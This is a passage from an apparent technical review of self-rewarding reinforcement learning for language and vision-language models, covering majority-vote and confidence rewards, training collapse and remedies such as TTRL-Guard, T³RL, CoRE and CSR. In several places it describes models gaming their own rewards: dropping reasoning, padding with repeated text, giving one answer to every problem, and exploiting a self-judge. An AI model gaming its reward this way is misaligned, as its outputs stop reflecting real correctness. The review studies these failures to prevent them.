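Unrelated gradients have $\rho = 0$, so 256 of them add up to a length of 16. Wilson and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.022 among answer-key gradients on questions with a correct majority. At that value, 256 gradients add up to about 41. The errors introduced by wrong votes had an average cosine of about 0.0002, no higher than that of random rewards, so 256 of them would add up to about 16. The useful part of the update therefore grows faster with batch size than the errors do.

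The team compared the overall direction of updates under different rewards with the direction under an answer key, correcting for the noise from a limited set of questions. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, although sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Reward | Cosine with the answer-key update |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.997 |
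| Answer key, about 20% of labels flipped at random | 1.011 |
| Answer key, about 20% flipped according to length | 0.287 |
| Separate reward model | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty, as in Intuitor | 0.902 |
| Response length | −0.415 |

Both sets of flipped labels contained the same share of errors, but in the length-based set the team marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, so every question pushed the policy towards shorter responses. A written judge that favours long answers also repeats its error across questions, so averaging over a large batch would not remove the bias.

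The close match for majority votes covers only questions that had both right and wrong responses, because Wilson's team could not make the comparison on the others. This excluded 92 of the 256 questions in the main batch, including those with no right response, where a vote can still reinforce a wrong answer.

Majority-vote training also helped on questions outside the training set. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Reinforcing the model's initial answer to each question could not have produced these corrections, so what it learned on questions where the vote was right must have carried over.

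Rewards from an answer key still improved accuracy more than vote rewards did. Across all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote rewards and to 84.5% with an answer key. If scattered errors within each batch had caused this gap, doubling the batch should have closed it, but it did not in an earlier comparison. Over nine steps, the errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The training runs used one model, and Qwen models sometimes improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the gradient measurements on five models are stronger evidence than the accuracy gains.

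Wilson's explanation fits He's results if we account for batch size. When a model trains on one problem at a time, that problem's label determines the whole update, so the model usually settles on its first answer. In a large and varied batch, a wrong label has little effect unless many other labels share its error. A widespread misconception would produce such shared errors, and many passes over the same few questions might too.

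A more general theory also relies on connections between questions. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, describe several methods that use no feedback as searches for the set of answers that is easiest to compress and in which each answer best predicts the others. An isolated error makes such a set harder to compress, but a consistent set of errors may not. They prove that this search maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy when it starts from a pretrained model. The proof concerns semi-supervised learning, where a learner has both labelled and unlabelled examples.

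### What the guarantees for repeated self-reward cover

Huang and colleagues analysed a single round of sharpening. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends their analysis to repeated rounds. The reward is the current policy's log-probability, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, and each round trains on $n$ pairs of responses with a loss similar to DPO's. The paper measures the initial model's lack of confidence by $\kappa_0$, the same quantity as the coverage coefficient $C$.

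For one round the result is a warning. There are hard cases in which any algorithm leaves the model giving its own favourite response a probability of at most 1/2, on a share of prompts of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models the training could choose from. If the initial model spreads its probability thinly, $\kappa_0$ is large and one round needs a great deal of data.

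For $T$ rounds, the paper bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac{c^{-1/2} + I_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad I_T = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{T-1}}}.$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that response and the next most likely one. The proof assumes that both stay above zero and that the class of models contains the best policy for each update. The term $I_T$ contains the influence of the initial model and shrinks exponentially with more rounds, so the paper concludes that more rounds overcome a poor initial model.

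The bound supports that conclusion only weakly. By definition, $c$ covers the initial model as well as the later ones, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The term $I_T$ is never larger than the other term, $c^{-1/2}$, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound, no matter how many there are. The assumption that $c$ stays well above zero throughout training also presupposes much of the stability that the theorem is meant to explain.

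The favourite response in the theorem is the model's own, whether or not it is correct, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer satisfies the guarantee perfectly. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports an experiment in which a system that trained on its own conclusions stayed perfectly consistent with the evidence it had accepted, but its accuracy on an outside test hardly changed. Adding independent checks raised that accuracy by at least 45 percentage points, to about 99%.

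The guarantee also has little bearing on written judgements, even though the paper presents it as an explanation of the loop that Yuan and colleagues introduced. In that loop, the model reads a response and grades it against criteria, and it can give a low grade to a response that it was likely to write. A log-probability reward cannot do this, because it is always higher for responses that the model is more likely to write. The theorem may explain why a model becomes more certain of its responses, but whether its written grades can identify better responses has to be tested empirically.

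## Why does training on agreement or confidence collapse, and can it be prevented?

Many of the gains from votes and confidence rewards came from short training runs or small sets of questions. In longer runs on a larger set, He and colleagues found that accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the self-reward kept rising. Researchers call this later stage *collapse*.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

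In their main experiment, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. One run based rewards on majority vote and another based them on the correct answers. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, with 32 responses to each problem. They also tracked *reward accuracy*, the share of rewards that match those an answer key would give.

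Early in training, the model trained with vote rewards did as well as the one trained with correct answers, and sometimes better. Then its reward accuracy and test scores fell while its average reward kept rising, so the decline could not be seen from the self-reward alone.

Poorly chosen settings could have caused this, so the team tuned the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for each of five self-rewards. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. A longer run combining the most stable choices still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data.

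Training collapsed sooner with more rollouts per question, even though more rollouts make each vote less noisy. A larger sample identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, so successive updates probably push more consistently towards it. Training also collapsed sooner with very small mini-batches, possibly because a wrong label distorts an update more when the update covers fewer questions.

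Warnings about this predate the 2026 experiments. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) examined self-training on majority votes, and He et al. cite it among the first reports of reward hacking with such rewards.

### Three patterns of collapse

The five rewards were majority votes, self-certainty, raw probability, token-level entropy and average log-probability. They failed in three ways.

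Performance declined most slowly when the reward was based on votes or self-certainty, and neither reward led to collapse within one pass through the data. A vote depends only on the final answer, so a model can't raise its reward by changing the length or wording of its reasoning. He et al. suggest that self-certainty is gentler than raw probability because it compares each token distribution with a uniform one instead of directly maximising the probability of the response.

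**Very short answers.** Every extra token lowers a response's raw probability, so the policy learned to leave out its reasoning.

The two entropy-based rewards average over tokens, so a model can raise them by adding predictable text, such as repeated sentences. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with probability 0.8 each, which gives an average log-probability of −0.22. If the model then repeats a sentence for 300 more tokens with probability 0.99 each, the average rises to −0.06, even though the solution is no better.

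He et al. suggest that dividing by length would probably remove the bias towards short answers. But average log-probability already divides by length, and it was one of the two rewards that led to repetition, so the change might replace short answers with repetitive ones.

### How a wrong majority takes over

Training on majority votes tends to entrench each question's first majority answer, right or wrong. This sharpening explains part of the decline, but it can't explain the worst runs. If every question kept its first majority answer, reward accuracy would settle near the share of questions whose first majority was right. But when He's team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on votes, reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200, so majorities that were right at first must have become wrong.

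A shortcut that earns reward on every question could cause the collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every problem. Its answers always agree, so every rollout earns the full reward. Because the model uses the same weights for all questions, a habit it learns on some can displace correct answers on others.

A right answer can also lose out on a single question when it starts almost as common as a wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 48% of the time and one wrong answer 52%. In a vote among 64 rollouts, the right answer wins about 37% of the time, so the pseudo-label changes often. If training raises the wrong answer's share to 60%, the right answer wins only about 5% of votes. At 70%, it wins fewer than one in a thousand, so the model almost never receives a reward for it again.

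Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call the period before this happens the *extinction window*. They tracked individual problems while training three models with TTRL, the standard majority-vote method. For problem $i$ at step $t$, they measure how unsettled the vote is with the *flip rate*,

$$\mathrm{FR}_i^t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{\,s} \neq \hat{y}_i^{\,s-1}\big],$$

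where $\hat{y}_i^{\,s}$ is the pseudo-label at step $s$ and $W$ is the number of recent steps counted. If the label changed in three of the last ten steps, the flip rate is 0.3.

The team looked at MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at or never learned to solve. At the start, the right answer won about 58% of the votes on these problems, but by the last third of training it won almost none. The right answer appeared in 41.1% of sampled responses while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it had fallen. The flip rate fell before test accuracy did and can be computed without an answer key, so it can serve as an early warning. A low flip rate alone does not show that something is wrong, because the vote also settles when the model has found the right answer.

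Lin and colleagues estimate that, across the three models and two benchmarks, the models got worse at 21.6% of problems during training and learned to solve only 0.7%. Results varied greatly between models. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got worse at 13.8% of problems, while Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of them, got worse at only 0.8%.

The paper's figures for the Llama model are hard to reconcile. It reports that accuracy fell on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems in one passage and on about 60% in others, with an average drop of 63 points on those problems. Even the lower share would reduce overall accuracy by about 34 points, and no other group of problems improved enough to compensate. Yet the model's reported score on the same benchmark rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The model probably did lose right answers, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

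Majority voting is least reliable on hard problems, where a model has most to learn. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of questions on which the most common answer was wrong rose sharply with the difficulty of the benchmark. Pseudo-labels also tend to become less accurate in self-play, where a model writes increasingly difficult questions for itself.

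### Training on fewer questions

The simplest remedy is to use less data. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on votes for 600 steps, using sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When the team repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

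He et al. suggest that a model trained on a few problems changes its answers to those problems without altering its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of 0.057 from its starting point, about half that of the model trained on 512.

Another likely reason is that a small training set soon stops providing a signal. With 32 problems, the model sees each one 600 times, and once all rollouts for a problem agree, GRPO's advantages are zero. With 16,384 problems, the model sees each only about once, so every batch contains new disagreements that the vote can resolve, correctly or not.

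This makes test-time training a fairly safe use of votes. When He's team trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. In a run on DAPO-17k with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell. Within the lengths tested, a small dataset therefore prevented general collapse rather than delaying it. But a small dataset also limits what a model can learn, and the model can still lose some right answers. Lin and colleagues trained on benchmarks of at most a few hundred problems, and the model got worse on many of them.

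### Acting while the vote is still open

Lin and colleagues used the flip rate to build TTRL-Guard, which changes vote training in three ways:

- It reduces the weight of a question's update when its pseudo-label has been changing often, so that a few lucky votes for a wrong answer do less harm.
- While the flip rate is high, it gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. A right answer in second place can then survive for longer.
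- It skips some updates on questions whose vote was once contested but now strongly favours one answer. If that answer is wrong, more training would only entrench it.

Compared with TTRL, TTRL-Guard raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The 7B model's largest gain, from 15.6% to 24.1% on AIME 2025, amounts to fewer than three of the contest's thirty problems.

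With the method, the Llama model got worse on 28.0% of MATH-500 problems, down from 60.2%. But on the problems where it still got worse, its score fell by an average of 75 points, up from 63, so the method prevented some declines but not the most severe ones.

TTRL-Guard slows the takeover by wrong answers but can't guarantee preventing it, because it has no evidence about which answer is right. Lin and colleagues say it works best when a model already solves about 30–70% of the problems. With a much weaker model, there may be no minority of correct answers to protect. The best settings also vary between datasets, and choosing them well would normally require some problems with known answers.

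### Checking votes with a tool

Liao and colleagues' method, T³RL, adds evidence that doesn't depend on how often the model gives an answer. A second language model reads each rollout and writes a short Python program to solve the problem independently. An interpreter runs the program, and the rollout passes if its answer matches the program's output. A rollout that passes gets $\omega$ votes, and any other gets one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and training then proceeds as in TTRL.

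With $\omega = 5$, the setting that worked best for one of the models, each rollout that passes counts as five votes and each of the others counts as one. Suppose 30 rollouts give a wrong answer and two of them pass, while 14 give the right answer and eight pass. The right answer wins with $6 + 8 \times 5 = 46$ votes to $28 + 2 \times 5 = 38$, whereas an ordinary vote would have rewarded the wrong answer by 30 to 14.

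T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, with average gains of 1.5 to 2.9 points per model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. With 16 rollouts per question, T³RL brought the same model to 20.0% on AIME and used about 60% fewer tokens than TTRL with 64 rollouts, even counting the verifier's tokens.

Both T³RL and TTRL-Guard were tested on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the two papers report different baselines for MATH-500. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

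| Benchmark | TTRL, Lin and colleagues | TTRL-Guard | TTRL, Liao and colleagues | T³RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 19.5 | 13.3 | 17.1 |
| AMC | 31.3 | 36.8 | 31.3 | 34.2 |
| MATH-500 | 52.1 | 57.3 | 61.6 | 63.3 |

The two TTRL scores on MATH-500 differ by 9.5 points, more than either remedy gained on that benchmark. Comparing results within each paper is therefore more informative than comparing them across papers.

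An outside check helped most clearly on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on votes lowered a 1.5B model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. T³RL raised it to 78.5% by using the program Z3, which tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true.

The check depends on the quality of the code the verifier writes. A verifier with 0.5 billion parameters often copied the rollout's answer into its program and printed it, and a 0.5B policy trained with this verifier averaged 14.3%, below TTRL's 15.7%. Even the 1.5B verifier used in the main experiments was right about only 73–75% of rollouts, so counting only the rollouts that passed was less reliable than giving them extra votes.

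Verification also changed few labels on the hardest problems, 5.4% on AIME 2024 compared with 12.9% on MATH-500. When a model rarely finds the right answer, the tool has few correct rollouts to confirm.

Liao and colleagues also had the policy write the checking programs. On AIME 2024 this raised Qwen3-4B from 36.4% to 39.8%, almost as much as the separate verifier did, but it raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only from 15.8% to 16.7%. The interpreter still provides an outside signal, because the policy can't control what its program will output. But the policy can still influence the reward by writing a bad program.

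When tool checks are accurate, they can prevent a wrong majority from taking over, which most other remedies cannot do. The reported runs don't show whether T³RL avoids collapse over thousands of steps on a large dataset.

A model may not need a tool to judge its own answers when the task is easy to check. He and colleagues trained models on the Countdown number puzzle, using the models' own written verdicts as the reward. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the judge, but then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. Self-reward therefore does not always lead to collapse, although a puzzle with such simple rules is a favourable case.

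### Looking at the reasoning behind each answer

*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) also uses information that a vote discards, namely how similar the rollouts are and how confident the model was in each. It builds a network of the rollouts for a question, linking those that give the same answer. A link is stronger when the two texts are similar and the model was confident in both. A procedure called replicator dynamics starts with equal weight on every rollout and repeatedly shifts weight to those with the strongest links, until one group remains. That group's answer becomes the pseudo-label, and rollouts with closer ties to the group receive higher rewards.

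Mehrish and Vascon derive when a right minority can win. Suppose $n$ rollouts give the right answer and a larger number $m$ give the same wrong answer. Let $c_{\mathrm{right}}$ and $c_{\mathrm{wrong}}$ be the strength of the links within each group before the adjustment for confidence, and let $\delta$ be the right group's lead in average token log-probability. The right answer wins if, approximately,

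$$\frac{c_{\mathrm{right}}}{c_{\mathrm{wrong}}} > e^{-\delta/\tau}\,\frac{m-1}{n-1},$$

where $\tau$ controls the influence of confidence and is 0.25 in the experiments.

In one geometry problem, 14 of 64 rollouts answered 35° and only eight gave the right answer, 75°. If the model had been equally confident in both answers, the 75° group's links would have had to be $13/7 \approx 1.86$ times as strong as the 35° group's for CoRE to choose 75°. CoRE's settings keep link strengths between 0.55 and 1, so the ratio can't exceed about 1.82. But the model was slightly more confident in 75°, by 0.05, which lowered the required ratio to about 1.52, and CoRE chose 75°. Using the network without confidence gave 35°, as did a confidence-weighted vote without the network.

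Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE improved accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for TTRL. In three comparisons, it reached TTRL's final accuracy in 54–70% fewer steps. On 128 difficult MATH problems, it corrected ten wrong majority answers but overturned four right ones.

CoRE probably does more to delay the takeover of wrong answers than to prevent it. A wrong answer wins if the model is confident in it and reaches it by similar reasoning each time. Training also tends to raise confidence in whichever answer it rewards, so after a few bad updates the model may no longer be more confident in a correct minority answer than in the wrong majority one. Mehrish and Vascon don't report testing this in long runs.

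CoVo, the method in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, tracks how a response arrives at its answer. It divides the reasoning into steps and, after each one, calculates the model's probability for every final answer that appeared among the rollouts. *Consistency* is the share of steps at which the response's own answer is the most probable. *Volatility* measures how late in the response another answer was still the most probable. If another answer is the most probable only at the first two steps of a ten-step response, consistency is 0.8 and volatility is low.

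On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. CoVo groups the $G$ responses that share a final answer and gives them the reward

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathrm{Con}_i\,\big(\cos \mathrm{Vol}_i,\ \sin \mathrm{Vol}_i\big)\right\|,$$

plus a bonus for exploring less likely reasoning. Dividing by $G$ means that a large group has no automatic advantage, so a right minority can earn more than a wrong majority. However, the formula penalises volatility only when it varies within a group. If all the responses settle on their answer equally late, the reward is simply their average consistency.

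CoVo was only very slightly more accurate than voting. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on MATH-500 with CoVo and 67.8% with TTRL's voting, a difference of two problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% and 51.0%. Reward accuracy is better evidence for CoVo, since it stayed high during training with CoVo and was less stable with voting.

CoVo may therefore delay collapse, but a model can still have perfect consistency if it decides on a wrong answer at once and never considers another, or if it answers "0" to everything. He and colleagues did not include CoVo in the five rewards they tested, so it hasn't been tested in the same long training runs as votes and confidence measures.

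### Using collapse to choose a model

He and colleagues also use collapse to predict how much a pretrained model will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. Some models improve far more than others, and identifying them usually requires a full training run for each. The team proposes a test that takes less compute, in which they train the model on its own majority votes and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, called the *Model Collapse Step*. A model whose confidence tracks correctness should take longer to collapse, and should also have more useful knowledge for later training to bring out.

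Models differed greatly in how long they trained before collapsing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a version fine-tuned on example responses improved at first and collapsed later. Reward accuracy stayed above 0.8 throughout for a 1.5B Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but fell almost to zero for a pretrained Qwen model of the same size. In both families, the pretrained model started with more varied output but collapsed sooner, so initial variety doesn't predict stability.

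The team then compared the Model Collapse Step with how much seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models improved on AIME 2024 after training with correct answers. Models that collapsed later generally improved more. The Model Collapse Step predicted improvement at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between a model's accuracy in one attempt and its chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. That alternative fails on multiple-choice questions because a model that guesses 256 times will almost certainly be right at least once.

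The test takes less compute with settings that make models collapse sooner, and these settings don't change the ranking of the models much. Under them, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The tests used about 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

The evidence covers only seven models, which fall into two widely separated groups, so the measure may be better at identifying poor candidates than at ranking good ones. The measure also requires correct answers, although He and colleagues say it doesn't. The training runs without them, but finding the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% requires comparing the model's rewards with those from an answer key.

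## How do vision-language models reward themselves?

A vision-language model usually has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a series of vectors, and a language model, which processes those vectors together with the prompt. The language model has learned a great deal from text alone, so it can often give a plausible answer without using the picture. When asked the colour of a green banana in a photo, for example, the model may answer "yellow". Researchers call this a *language shortcut*. A *hallucination* is a statement that the image contradicts, such as a caption that mentions a dog when there is none.

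Self-reward can reinforce both errors, because the model has the same expectations when it judges as when it answers. It may approve "yellow" in a written judgement, assign it high confidence, and give it in all eight rollouts. Even training with an answer key doesn't force a model to use the picture. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with checkable answers raises benchmark scores even when training includes no visual information. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards that depend on what the picture contains.

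### Scoring each sentence against the image

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, added an image score to the iterative DPO loop. Their method, CSR, appeared in May, four months after the original loop for text. They trained LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, for three rounds on the same 13,000 or so images and prompts. Each round has four steps:

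1. The model writes several candidates for the first sentence of a response.
2. A program gives each candidate a text score and an image score, and combines them.
3. The program keeps the sentences with the highest and lowest combined scores. The model continues from each of them, one sentence at a time, until the responses are complete.
4. The program adds up the sentence scores. The responses with the highest and lowest totals form a preference pair for DPO, as in the original loop.

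The search keeps low-scoring sentences because DPO needs rejected responses that the model might write. When GPT-4 inserted errors into good responses instead, LLaVA already gave the altered responses a clearly lower probability, so training had less to correct.

The text score $R_T(s)$ of a sentence $s$ is its raw probability, which RLSC used as a reward for whole responses but which predicts accuracy only weakly. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL models to pick the better of two responses about an image, based on the probability the models assigned to each. On VL-RewardBench, a standard test for such judges, the 2B, 4B and 8B models were right on only 53–57% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

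The image score comes from CLIP, a separate model that converts pictures and texts into vectors and gives matching pairs similar ones. With $F_I$ for the picture's vector and $F_T$ for the sentence's, the score and the combined reward are

$$R_I(s) = \max\big(100\cos(F_I, F_T(s)),\,0\big), \qquad R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)R_T(s),$$

where $\lambda = 0.9$ in the main experiments. CLIP reads at most 77 tokens, so scoring one sentence at a time also keeps the text within its limit. LLaVA's own image encoder comes from CLIP, but the text encoder that CLIP uses for the comparison is not part of LLaVA. The image score is therefore an outside signal.

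The two scores have very different scales. The text score lies between 0 and 1, and a 20-token sentence with a probability of 0.9 per token scores 0.12. The image score can reach 100, and a typical cosine of 0.30 gives 30. With $\lambda = 0.9$, raising the cosine by 0.01 adds 0.9 to the reward, whereas the text score can add at most 0.1. Under these formulas, the image score would determine the result of almost every comparison.

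The paper describes no rescaling, but its results suggest that the team used some. It reports average rewards near 0.5, while the printed formula gives about 27 for a single typical sentence. Under that formula, training with only the image score should have been nearly identical to training with both scores, but the 7B model's average benchmark score was 67.5 with the image score alone and 72.4 with both. Without details of any rescaling, we can't tell from the weight of 0.9 how much each score counted.

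### How much the image score helped

Zhou and colleagues compared CSR with a plain self-rewarding loop, in which LLaVA chose the better of two of its own responses. They measured hallucination on 500 photos with CHAIR, which compares the objects mentioned in a photo's caption with the objects people labelled in the photo. The sentence-level CHAIR rate, despite its name, is the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object. LLaVA-Bench has 60 questions about 24 varied images.

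| Model and measure | Untrained | Plain self-rewarding | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, captions with an absent object | 48.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 |
| 7B, object mentions that are wrong | 14.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| 7B, LLaVA-Bench score | 63.4 | 61.2 | 71.1 |
| 13B, captions with an absent object | 48.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 13B, object mentions that are wrong | 14.1 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| 13B, LLaVA-Bench score | 70.7 | 65.6 | 74.7 |

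For the 7B model, most of the drop in hallucination came without an image score. Calibration lowered the rate by another three points, or 15 captions out of 500, which could be chance. The nine-point difference for the 13B model is better evidence that calibration helps. On LLaVA-Bench, the plain loop made both models worse and CSR made both better, though the test has only 60 questions.

In CSR, a larger image weight $\lambda$ reduced hallucinations. The 7B model's hallucination rate fell from 40.8% with $\lambda = 0.1$ to 28.2% with 0.5 and 21.0% with 0.9. The first round brought most of the improvement, and two more rounds lowered the rate only to 18.3%. The two CHAIR measures account for more than half of the gain in the 7B model's average over the twelve benchmark measures, so CSR improved general ability much less than it reduced hallucination.

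CHAIR counts only objects that a caption mentions but the picture doesn't contain, and CLIP may miss subtler mistakes. When Li and colleagues edited facts and shuffled or spliced sentences in 22,000 human-written captions, the median CLIP cosine similarity between caption and picture fell only from 0.303 to 0.294. This was partly because 43% of the edits came after CLIP's 77-token limit, a problem that CSR's shorter sentences avoid. A policy trained to raise CLIP scores could still learn to name the right objects but give them the wrong colours or positions.

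Zhou and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified linear model of training, an image score improves the output. The proof assumes that the right response depends mainly on the image, while the policy depends mainly on the text. It shows why correcting that imbalance should help, but it also assumes that the image score favours the right content.

### Answering from a description alone

CSR rewards a sentence for resembling the picture. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, instead reward a description for containing the information that a question requires. They released the method in August 2025 and later revised it. In the revised version, the model attempts each question twice:

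1. The model receives the image and the question. It writes a description of the image, then its reasoning and an answer. The answer reward is 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.
2. The same model receives the question and its own description, without the image, and answers again. The visual reward is 1 if this second answer is correct.

With $c$ for the description, $q$ for the question, $a^*$ for the correct answer and $f_\theta$ for the model's answer from text alone, the visual reward is

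$$r_{\mathrm{visual}} = \mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(c,q) = a^*\big].$$

Suppose the question is which year had the highest sales on a bar chart. "A bar chart of sales by year" is a true description, but it leaves out the sales figures the model needs for its second attempt. "Sales were 40 in 2019, 55 in 2020 and 30 in 2021" includes them, so it earns the reward.

The team computes a separate GRPO advantage for each attempt and combines the two training losses with equal weight, because adding the two rewards together would lose information. A useless description followed by a correct answer would total 1, and so would a good description followed by a reasoning error.

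Both of Vision-SR1's rewards need the correct answer. The model does the second reading of its description itself, so it doesn't need a separate visual judge, but that reading succeeds only if the resulting answer matches the answer key. Unlike CSR, Vision-SR1 therefore can't train on unlabelled questions.

The visual reward also has loopholes. A description passes the test if it states the answer, and any description passes if the model can guess the answer from the question alone. *Same Reward, Different Skills* gives some reason to worry about the first loophole. In that paper, the model's gain in finding objects in crowded scenes shrank by nearly two thirds when the training images came with captions that answered the question. This evidence is indirect because the captions were given in the prompt rather than written by the model.

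The team trained three models for 200 steps on about 47,000 questions from 24 public datasets. The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks of visual understanding, mathematics and hallucination.

| Model | Untrained | Answer reward only | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

For the two Qwen models, the answer key alone produced most of the improvement. An ablation kept the format with a description but removed the visual reward and the separate losses. The 7B model then averaged 50.3 and the 3B model 47.6, which were 1.9 and 1.2 points lower than with both components. Because the ablation removed both together, it doesn't isolate the visual reward's contribution. About three fifths of the 7B model's difference came from one benchmark, VisNumBench, which tests estimating quantities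 in pictures. On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult university-level questions, the ablated model scored higher, at 42.8 against 40.7.

Evidence that the method reduces shortcuts is mixed. The team had Google's Gemini-2.5-flash try to answer each question from the policy's description, and counted a shortcut when the policy had answered correctly but Gemini could not. The paper reports that the visual reward lowered the 7B model's average shortcut rate from 10.1% to 9.8%, but its figures for the seven benchmarks average about 8.7% both with and without the reward. For the 3B model, the benchmark figures average 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without it.

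On ViLP, a test designed to catch models that answer from what the text leads them to expect, the Qwen 7B model rose from 45.1% to 51.3% with answer rewards and to 52.6% with Vision-SR1. The largest difference between the two methods was on OmniSpatial, a test of spatial reasoning, where the same model scored 31.1% with answer rewards and 44.2% with Vision-SR1. MiMo-VL-7B scored only 2.3 points higher on OmniSpatial with Vision-SR1 than with answer rewards.

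Training on images also made the Qwen 7B model somewhat worse at text tasks. Its score on the text-only MATH-500 fell from 73.4% to 68.2% with answer rewards, but only to 70.8% with Vision-SR1. The second attempt gives the model practice at reasoning from text, which may explain the smaller loss. It also slows training, with twenty steps taking about 13 hours instead of 10.5.

### Votes on questions about images

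Majority voting needs neither CLIP nor an answer key. *First SFT, Second RL, Third UPT* (2025) applied it to vision-language models in MM-UPT, a method that works like TTRL. MM-UPT takes its questions from existing datasets, while later systems such as VisPlay also have the model write them. MM-UPT's average score on four visual mathematics benchmarks ranged from 51.2% to 53.2%, depending on the training set.

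Nothing in the vote checks the picture, so a shared misreading of a diagram wins as easily as a correct reading. In March 2026, a team from the phone maker OPPO and Tsinghua University tried to correct this with a judge. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, sample eight rollouts per question and replace the majority vote with EMPO's softer reward, the answer's frequency $\hat{p}(a)$ among the rollouts. A frozen judge then looks at the image, the question and each rollout, and gives a score $s$ between 0 and 1. Half of the score is for the correctness of the answer, 30% for the reasoning and 20% for the use of the image. The reward is

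$$R = \hat{p}(a)\,g(s), \qquad g(s) = 1 + 0.2\,\sigma(s-0.95) - 0.2\,\sigma(0.40-s),$$

minus 0.5 if the rollout breaks the required format.

The function $g$ limits the damage a bad judgement can do. With these settings, it ranges from about 0.94 for the worst score to 1.03 for the best. Suppose four of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, three give the right one and one gives something else. Even if the judge gives the wrong rollouts the worst score and the right ones the best, each of the four gets a reward of $0.5 \times 0.94 = 0.47$ and each right one only $0.375 \times 1.03 = 0.39$. Four to three is the closest ratio two unequal counts can have among eight rollouts, so the judge can never give a less common answer a higher reward than a more common one, and can only break ties between equally common answers and rank rollouts that share an answer.

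A last step converts the eight rewards into advantages:

$$A_k = R_k - \log\sum_{j=1}^{8}\exp(R_j).$$

This is the logarithm of the share that rollout $k$ would receive if the group divided its probability in proportion to $\exp(R)$. Rollouts with similar rewards keep similar shares, which the team expects to preserve variety. The following ablation used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and averaged accuracy on MathVision, a set of competition problems with pictures, and DynaMath, which varies the details of each problem.

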